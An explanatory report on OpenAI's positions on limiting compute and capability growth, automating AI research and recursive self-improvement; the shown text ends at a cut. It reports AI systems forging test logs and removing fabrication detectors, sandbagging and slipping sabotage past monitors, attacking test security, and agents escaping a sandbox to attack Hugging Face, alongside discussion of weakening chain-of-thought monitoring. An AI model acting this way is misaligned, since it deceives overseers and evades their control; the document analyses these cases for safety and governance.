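# What OpenAI has said about limiting AI growth rates and recursive self-improvement

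## What did OpenAI propose to limit in 2023, and why?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has said since 2023 that the fastest AI developers may one day need to limit how quickly their systems improve. It proposed this in two short texts in the first half of that year, a few months after it released ChatGPT.

In 2023, OpenAI used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and more capable than the first AGI. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff might last years, while a fast one could be over in months or, as some people have argued, in days or hours.

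Compute is the amount of computation used to train, test or run AI models. In practice it means specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In its full form, it would need little or no human work. It is the most obvious way a takeoff could become fast, because the pace of research would no longer depend on how many researchers a company can hire.

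### A limit on compute, "at some point"

The earlier of the two texts is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Altman that OpenAI published in February 2023. The essay covers the proposed limit in half a sentence. Altman wanted independent audits before companies release new systems. He wrote that, at some point, outside review might also become important before training starts, and the most advanced efforts might have to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new ...".

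The sentence commits OpenAI to very little. "At some point" sets no date and no test for when that point has come. The limit would apply only to the most advanced efforts, so less advanced developers could increase their compute as fast as they liked. It also depends on the leading developers agreeing, so OpenAI could carry on if its rivals refused. Because the agreement would limit only the rate of growth, compute would still rise every year, but more slowly.

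Altman was firmer about slowing down later in the essay, when he discussed AI that speeds up its own development. He thought such a system could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and expected the final stages to go fast even if the start was slow. He wrote that coordination among AGI efforts "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". He thought this was true even if alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to act on good values) needed no extra time, because society might still need it. He did not define a critical juncture or say who would declare one. He also asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight into runs above a certain size.

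### A limit on capability, with inspectors

Three months later, OpenAI proposed a different limit, on how fast frontier AI capability grows. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, assumed that AI might, within ten years, outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. It suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a single project for many of the existing efforts to join. Or the developers could agree to hold "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain rate per year, which the document did not specify.

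A new international authority would back the agreement. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would have to admit the authority's inspectors. The authority could also require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The three wanted no licences or audits for companies or open-source projects below the threshold, and they wanted the authority to deal only with existential risk, not with questions such as what an AI may say.

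OpenAI also gave two reasons for not proposing to stop the development of superintelligence. It expected benefits in education, creative work and economic growth, and it thought stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argued that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, that the number of groups trying is rising, and that a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

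That second reason also weakens the case for their own proposal. If building superintelligence gets cheaper every year, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, and inspections will have to expand towards the surveillance regime that the three thought unworkable. A speed limit is still easier to defend than a ban, though it has the same problem to a lesser degree. It has to cover only a handful of companies at first, and it leaves participants most of what they want, so they have less reason to cheat.

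In November 2026, Altman again asked for limits on capability, specifically on how smart superintelligence can get "relative to people" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### How far apart the two limits are

A developer can make a more capable model by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. Researchers call the second algorithmic efficiency, although a good part of it comes from better training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the two are usually combined into "effective compute", which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, the developer in effect has three times as much compute.

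A limit on capability has to restrict the whole of that product, while a limit on compute restricts only one factor. How much this matters depends on how fast the other factor, efficiency, improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and efficiency has improved twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several narrower measurements. In one, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year. Another, based on the falling price of running open models, comes to 3.2x a year. Epoch AI's post has a higher best guess of about 10x a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x.

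The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take, assuming fivefold growth in compute and either 3x or 10x growth in efficiency.

| Growth of training compute | Effective compute, efficiency at 3x a year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Effective compute, efficiency at 10x a year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 15x a year | 2.6 years | 50x a year | 1.8 years |
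| 2.5x a year | 7.5x a year | 3.4 years | 25x a year | 2.1 years |
| None | 3x a year | 6.3 years | 10x a year | 3.0 years |

Halving the growth of compute delays the thousandfold gain by less than a year in either case. Even freezing compute entirely, which goes far beyond what Altman suggested, leaves effective compute growing threefold or tenfold a year. Under a capability limit, the allowed growth in compute would depend on efficiency. Suppose the developers had agreed to limit growth in effective compute to 7.5x a year. With efficiency growing 3x, they could still expand training compute 2.5 times. If efficiency growth rose to 10x, they would have to cut training compute by a quarter.

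Multiplying the two factors makes them look more independent than they are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, and found that all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of about 7.9x in small training runs. It extrapolated that at 2023 training budgets, the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave a gain of 352x. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that help more at larger scale, and a freeze on compute would stop that progress too. It is hard to say how much, because the experiments were many thousands of times smaller than the training runs in question. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which fits better with improvements in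 data than with gains from scale.

Automated research would directly increase the efficiency factor. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a compute limit doesn't address what happens if such a system works. Whether efficiency gains would then accelerate depends on how much further progress each increase in research effort produces. According to Epoch AI, progress accelerates if these returns are above 1, because each round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next, and fizzles out if they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Automated researchers also need compute for their experiments, so a cap that covered experiments might still restrain them.

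OpenAI's February 2023 proposal covers only compute "used for creating new models", which leaves unclear exactly what counts. Final training runs obviously do. Small experiments probably do, and running an existing model to write training data for the next one might or might not. Companies can also easily move chips between uses. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its GPT-6 Astra model into higher-security environments, and over the following week the computing capacity assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026).

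However, a compute limit is much easier to enforce than a capability limit. An inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter before a training run begins. Capability can be measured only by testing the trained model, and benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one numerical scale, which it also uses to detect accelerations. No such scale was in place when OpenAI proposed a yearly limit on capability growth. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hoped to enforce that limit by tracking compute and energy, so in practice their inspectors would have measured compute, which was what the February proposal sought to limit.

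### Why a slow takeoff, and why start early

Altman gave two reasons for wanting gradual change. First, people, policymakers and institutions would have time to see what was happening, adjust the economy and pass regulation. Second, developers would learn from releasing weaker systems, which he thought better than having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. OpenAI has kept to the second reason. Its later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which developers learn from "iterative deployment", or releasing one system after another, rather than from theory alone.

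Altman gave a separate argument for why a company that wants a slow takeoff should hurry towards AGI. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his argument. He used a two-by-two matrix in which AGI arrives soon or late and the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. "Many of us" think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff, he wrote. He added that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

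A compute overhang is existing computing capacity that nobody yet uses for AI, so progress could jump once somebody does. Suppose the first AGI arrives early and needs nearly all the chips its makers can buy. Anyone who wants a much larger successor then has to wait years for factories to produce more chips. If the same AGI arrives a decade later, after chips have become cheap and plentiful, its makers could run vast numbers of copies, or train something a thousand times bigger, almost at once.

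Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on compute, and that this room is itself an overhang. Another thought he was describing a scenario in which work on AGI stops for ten years while chips keep improving. The argument is strongest on the second reading, and if progress toward AGI is limited by chips rather than ideas. If AGI instead depends on a single missing idea, developers who buy chips while they look for it are building up the overhang themselves.

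The argument also fits badly with the compute limit in the same essay. If the leading developers limit their training runs while chipmakers keep producing at the same rate, unused computing capacity builds up, and whoever leaves the agreement first can use it. A limit on growth causes a smaller buildup than a halt would, but chipmakers would also have to slow down to prevent it entirely.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, objected that OpenAI's essay put caution off until later. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while it goes on pumping oil. He thought OpenAI was likewise promising to behave well at some indefinite later time, while its products brought that time closer. The forecast date for superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031. He suspected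 this was an over-reaction, but taken at face value it left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He also thought the case for gradual change supported a much slower schedule than OpenAI's. A company that believed in it would release a system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

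Alexander then tried to make a better case for OpenAI than the essay did. In his version, a careful company with a two-year lead can use that lead only once, so it should race now and slow down later, because two extra years of safety research are worth more when dangerous systems are close than when the most advanced AI is a chatbot. Racing would also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so later progress would depend on compute, which grows slowly and visibly. An early, frightening accident would also leave the world more time to respond.

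He did not believe it. OpenAI's lead had lasted only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The alignment researchers he knew were already fully occupied with existing systems. Above all, the plan requires companies that are racing today to become cautious when caution would hurt them most. He still gave OpenAI credit for its Charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, whereas the compute limit had no trigger. He called the Charter's commitment a great start, but asked for firmer triggers and a statement of who decides when they apply.

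### Chips, data centres and the overhang

Altman's plans for chips soon made the overhang argument harder to defend. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, compared the plan with the essay from a year earlier. If a shortage of compute keeps a takeoff slow, a large increase in the supply of chips makes AGI come sooner and the takeoff after it faster. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the money, but noted that one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

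An overhang consists of idle capacity, so chips that go straight into AI data centres don't add to it. Developers who put each new batch to work get somewhat better systems each time and have a chance to notice problems along the way. This is a fair argument for using chips as they arrive, but a much weaker one for making them arrive faster. The first AGI would still have far more hardware to run on, and its developers could switch that hardware from serving customers to research.

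OpenAI is expanding fast enough to make limits on growth a practical question. Its computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. In January 2025 the company set out to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. In April 2026 it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had passed that mark, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. In August it took a 20-year lease on a further 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, and the chipmaker Nvidia is backing the financing of the first half, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about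 $50 billion.

Much of this capacity has not been built yet. The 10 gigawatts are signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. Its target for 2030 is 30 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026). To reach that target, electrical power would have to grow about 1.7x a year from 2025, well below the recent tripling, although newer chips do more with each watt. Much of the capacity will also serve customers, a use that the limit proposed in February 2023 would not have covered.

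OpenAI publicly justifies the build-out by citing demand. "The only responsible way to meet it is to build more compute, faster", the company wrote in April 2026. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), added in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety. Neither text addresses the argument about compute overhang, although Lovely had said in 2024 that he would like to hear from Altman if Altman had changed his mind. The April post warns of a "capability overhang", but OpenAI uses that term for the gap in productivity between people who use AI heavily and people who don't.

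## Why does OpenAI aim to automate AI research, and how far has it got?

A footnote in Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* suggested that OpenAI had no plans for self-improving AI. Silver, an American statistician who had interviewed Altman, described self-improvement as training an AI "on how to make a better AI". He wrote that even Altman had told him this possibility was "really scary" and that OpenAI "isn't pursuing it". Only "really scary" is a quotation from Altman. The rest is Silver's paraphrase, so it is unclear exactly what Altman ruled out.

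The forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* reproduces the footnote, but its author suspected a misunderstanding. The author knew of no public promise by OpenAI to avoid automating AI research and had the impression that automating it was part of the plan. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each level requires, warned that a model able to do AI research fully autonomously "could set off an intelligence explosion", but this warning is not a promise not to build one. The post also quotes reporting that, according to internal OpenAI documents, the company planned to test a project called Strawberry on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

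One commenter suggested that Altman's remark would be true if he was disowning only models that improve themselves continuously without human involvement. OpenAI could still have been working on models that each help people build the next one. The commenter took this distinction from a 2015 blog post in which Altman suggested that regulators make self-improving software require "human intervention to move forward on each iteration". Altman was not very optimistic that such rules would prevent anything except accidents. The rules also wouldn't limit the speed of progress, since people could approve a new generation every month.

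### "The takeoff has started"

By June 2025 Altman was describing self-improvement as already under way. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog, he wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back.) He argued that AI was already smarter than people in many ways, and that the least likely part of the work, the insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3, was done. He was using "takeoff" more loosely than OpenAI's 2023 texts, where it meant the passage from AGI to superintelligence. That passage could hardly have begun, since Altman described the AI of 2025 as "something close to AGI". He seems to have meant that the process leading up to it had started.

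He described AI research as the most important part of that process. He wrote that some scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that the rate of progress would obviously be different if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or a month. He called using AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement," while granting that it is not the same as a system autonomously rewriting its own code.

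Altman described two more feedback loops. In the first, useful AI creates economic value, which pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. In the second, once people have built the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. A fast takeoff would most likely come from the research loop, because a lab can adopt a better algorithm within days, while a chip plant takes years to build. The other two loops would then determine how much hardware was available for research.

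Altman nonetheless expected the change to feel manageable. He argued that people get used to each new ability and start wondering about the next one, and that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This fits growth at a constant rate, because an exponential curve has the same shape from every point on it, but the research loop would raise the rate. If next year brings a decade's worth of research, last year is a poor guide to how next year will feel. In 2015, Altman had written that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he also allowed for a gradual path.

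Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, took the post's title as a sign that Altman was in the slow-takeoff camp, "or at least, slowish", and reported that others accused Altman of hype. The post does little to settle the matter because it describes how the transition will feel, and people can adapt calmly to a change that is still too fast for anyone to test the systems properly.

### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

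In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set target dates for automating AI research. Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". In a written summary, he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". He said OpenAI was telling the public anyway because of the potential impact.

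Descriptions of the 2028 system have varied. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. The company's plan was vaguer in June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028 and would work "in tandem with our own researchers". They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing.

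The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The new goal is easier to meet, because OpenAI gave no number for "a significant fraction" and could count it in tasks, code or computing time. But the company's direction did not change. In the same OpenAI document, the company lists the automated researcher first among its three main goals and predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years.

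### How far the automation has got

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI also set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the results, so the announcement is best read as the company's judgement of its own tools, backed by some informative data.

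| What OpenAI measured | Result, 2026 | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents across the research organisation | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Whether the work was any good |
| Model use by the median researcher, at the prices outside customers pay | Over $600 a day in mid-August | How much research the money bought |
| Model use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day | The same |
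| Successful tasks of four to eight hours | Over half involved at least one human intervention | How much the person contributed |

An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, writing code and running it. For the first figure, OpenAI counted agents' running time in units of eight hours, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. A single agent running around the clock logs three agent-workdays a day, so the figure is equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running continuously. That is still a large change, since before June 2026 total agent running time was below total human working time.

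Spending is also a poor measure of research speed. The median researcher's daily use stayed around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 within weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, guessed that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the increase reflects how eagerly researchers took to a new model, and perhaps what it cost to run. It probably doesn't mean that research became four times faster in those weeks.

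The deeper problem is that research has many steps, and speeding up some of them makes the others the bottleneck. If agents make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents do their part of the work ten times faster and that part is half of the total, research as a whole speeds up only 1.8 times. The speedup is 3.6 times if their part is 80% of the work, and 6.9 times if it is 95%. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the pace if half of the work stayed with people. The formula is a simplification, because researchers who have agents will change what they do, for instance by trying ideas that previously weren't worth the effort. But it explains why activity can grow many times over while progress speeds up much less. OpenAI likewise says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers'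 effort, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the metrics.

Compute is another bottleneck. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if an agent writes the code in five minutes. In data going back to January 2025, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew a lot over that time.

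To find out what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted the tokens (the chunks of text that models produce) into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in all six between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, while technical help and monitoring training runs rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which suggests that people still choose the direction. However, a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out, so token counts would understate an agent's influence on planning.

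The success rates are the most relevant of these figures. They generally rose from January to July, but an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rates will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents can do. The intervention figure is also limited, because it counts fixing a file path the same as supplying the missing idea.

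OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. This uneven performance creates bottlenecks, because a lab whose agents are excellent at one step and poor at the next still has to wait for people to do the second step.

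By late 2026, OpenAI had agents that did a large amount of research work, though people still directed much of it. OpenAI concluded in September that the tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That is plausible, but none of the figures above measures the acceleration.

### Why do it at all?

OpenAI gives several reasons for automating research, and the one most closely tied to safety is that AI could help solve alignment. Altman and Pachocki argued in June that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that their researchers need AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. In *An Alien Mind*, published on the same day as OpenAI's September measurements, Pachocki (2026) wrote that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to situations unlike its training. He thought people were unlikely to develop one soon without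 more powerful AI. He added that past progress on alignment has been intertwined with general progress. For example, developers could check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent only after they had built models that reason in writing.

A system good enough to do alignment research is probably good enough to do capability research too, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Which kind of research benefits more then depends on how a lab divides its agents between the two and how well it can check their work. Pachocki gave a reason for pessimism about the checking in his own essay, where he wrote that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. For example, it is easier to measure whether code runs faster than whether a model will behave well in a situation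 nobody has tried.

An early experiment described by Kahn shows how this can go wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from the start-up Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune, repeatedly rewrote its own code. Over 80 generations it raised its score on a common programming test from 20% to 50%, but it also sometimes forged logs of software tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for reducing these fabrications, it often did so, but in some cases it removed the markers used to detect the fabrications. The researchers caught the cheating easily because they could see every change to the code. Labs may not be able to monitor stronger systems as easily, since Pachocki reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing".

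Automated alignment research can still be useful, because people can verify much of what such a system would produce, such as a bug in a monitoring tool or a case in which a model misbehaves, without trusting the system that found it. The argument therefore supports using AI heavily on alignment under close supervision. It supports full RSI much less well, because that would remove the people who do the checking. OpenAI concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

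Pachocki considered defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wrote that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Kahn called the argument circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

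But if criminals or rival states will have dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does, a good defence does make its customers safer. The argument is circular only when the labs asking for better defences are also the source of the threat. This has happened at least once, in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki's point about the present is also narrower than his conclusion. He saw a short window for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. That is a reason to get existing models to defenders quickly, but it does not by itself require training the next ones at full speed.

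The remaining reason is competition. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it sees no other way "to remain at the frontier" of AI research. He compared this with the company's decision around 2017 to seek far more compute than it had planned, because it thought this was necessary to lead the field and so influence how AGI affects the world. On this view, automated research is another way to turn compute into intelligence, and a lab that doesn't use it will fall behind those that do.

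This is probably right as a prediction about any single company, but it is incomplete as a justification, because every lab can reason the same way, and together they then move faster than any of them may think wise. Pachocki recognized this problem. He stressed that his words did not imply that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, was "the right collective action", and he wanted everyone to choose consciously how to proceed, which for him included slowing down where necessary.

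Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was already choosing what its models get better at. Pachocki had described RSI as where the current path leads. But he had also said that OpenAI could improve its models at mathematics research and did not prioritise this, because RSI and automated alignment research felt more urgent. A company that can make that choice can also steer its models away from RSI, though this would weaken its position somewhat. Mowshowitz would have preferred AI that was worse at RSI and better at mathematics or medical research, and he blamed competitive pressure for pushing the other way.

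## When has OpenAI said that development should slow, and has it slowed its own?

Ten months before Pachocki asked everyone to choose consciously how to proceed, OpenAI briefly raised the same choice in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), posted on November 6. The company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and thought safety and alignment research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as RSI came closer.

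OpenAI named a decision the world might face and offered evidence to help with it, but did not call for a slowdown, say which way it leaned, or say who would decide. A slowdown of the whole field, like the limits proposed in 2023, would need OpenAI's rivals to take part. In the next sentence of the post, OpenAI takes the firmer position that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. But a lab can run self-improving systems for months before it releases anything, so a rule about deployment may take effect too late unless it also covers use inside the lab.

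The post describes two views of AI and proposes different oversight for each. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society has time to adapt and ordinary policy works. OpenAI applied this view to AI at roughly the level of late 2025, and wanted almost no new regulation for most developers and uses, and no "50-state patchwork" of American laws. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much about this, so it expected to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

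This has some merit, since a law that takes three years to pass cannot govern a takeoff that lasts one year. But OpenAI gave governments no way to tell when the first view had stopped being true, and in the same post it said existing systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. By September 2026 its emphasis had changed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. He wrote that OpenAI will keep supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety until Congress acts.

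### A promise to halt

OpenAI's most specific commitment on self-improvement is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, from April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two levels for self-improvement.

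| Level | What the AI can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet the framework's High standard for security controls |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

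The High level requires better security but no slowdown. At the Critical level, the second sign would appear very late. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. A lab that completed such a step every four weeks for three months would have about three new generations of models before it met the test. Any early warning has to come from the other sign, a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI has not defined. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism and argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three areas with no outside evaluators.

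OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released on September 3, also lists no outside tester for self-improvement, although the firm Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its biology skills. Independent testing of self-improvement would be harder to arrange because some of the most informative tests use OpenAI's own research. In one, Astra had to debug 41 real problems from internal experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It scored 78%, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of the High level.

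Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. The announcement is compatible with the debugging score, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer and debugging is only one skill. Still, the framework defines the High level by how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, which a debugging score measures only indirectly.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

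This makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build a known weapon, a second such model may add little risk. But every lab that automates its research runs its own risk of losing control, and OpenAI's safeguards would remain just as useful if a rival dropped its own. A strict reading of the first condition might therefore rule out the exception for self-improvement, while a loose reading would let the least careful lab set the standard, with OpenAI slightly above it.

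### Pachocki's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Pachocki went further than the 2025 post. Based on internal results, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki's case for slowing is largely about monitoring. OpenAI's main check on how its models behave in new situations is to read their written reasoning, or chain of thought. This check depends on how the models are trained. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to grade the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons why the method is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.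 They can also do more without writing anything down.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support him. Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

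OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This result is harder to interpret once monitoring has weakened, because a model that writes down fewer incriminating thoughts could also receive fewer flags. Tests of a model's actions are less affected by this problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one in which the model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being tested.

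Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He used "safety bars" to mean standards that a developer must meet before continuing. He wanted to develop them from company policies such as the Preparedness Framework, make them widely mandatory, and have outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce them.

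In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree first and limit growth afterwards. Pachocki reversed the order, so that labs would slow down before any agreement and stop holding back once common rules were in place. He did not say how much they should slow down. The phrases "maximum speed" and "much longer" are also vague enough that any lab could argue that it is already going slower, or that the time to slow down has not come.

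One objection to slowing voluntarily is that a lab that slows alone falls behind, and Pachocki's own reason for pursuing RSI was to stay at the frontier. Part of an answer is in his essay, where he expected confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. A lab that cannot tell what its agents are doing risks losing weeks to a breach, so some of the slowing would be in its own interest. That argument fails for a lab that underestimates the danger or thinks it can get through the next few months without an accident. Voluntary slowdowns would do little to restrain such a lab, which is a good reason to want the mandatory rules as well.

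### What OpenAI would do alone

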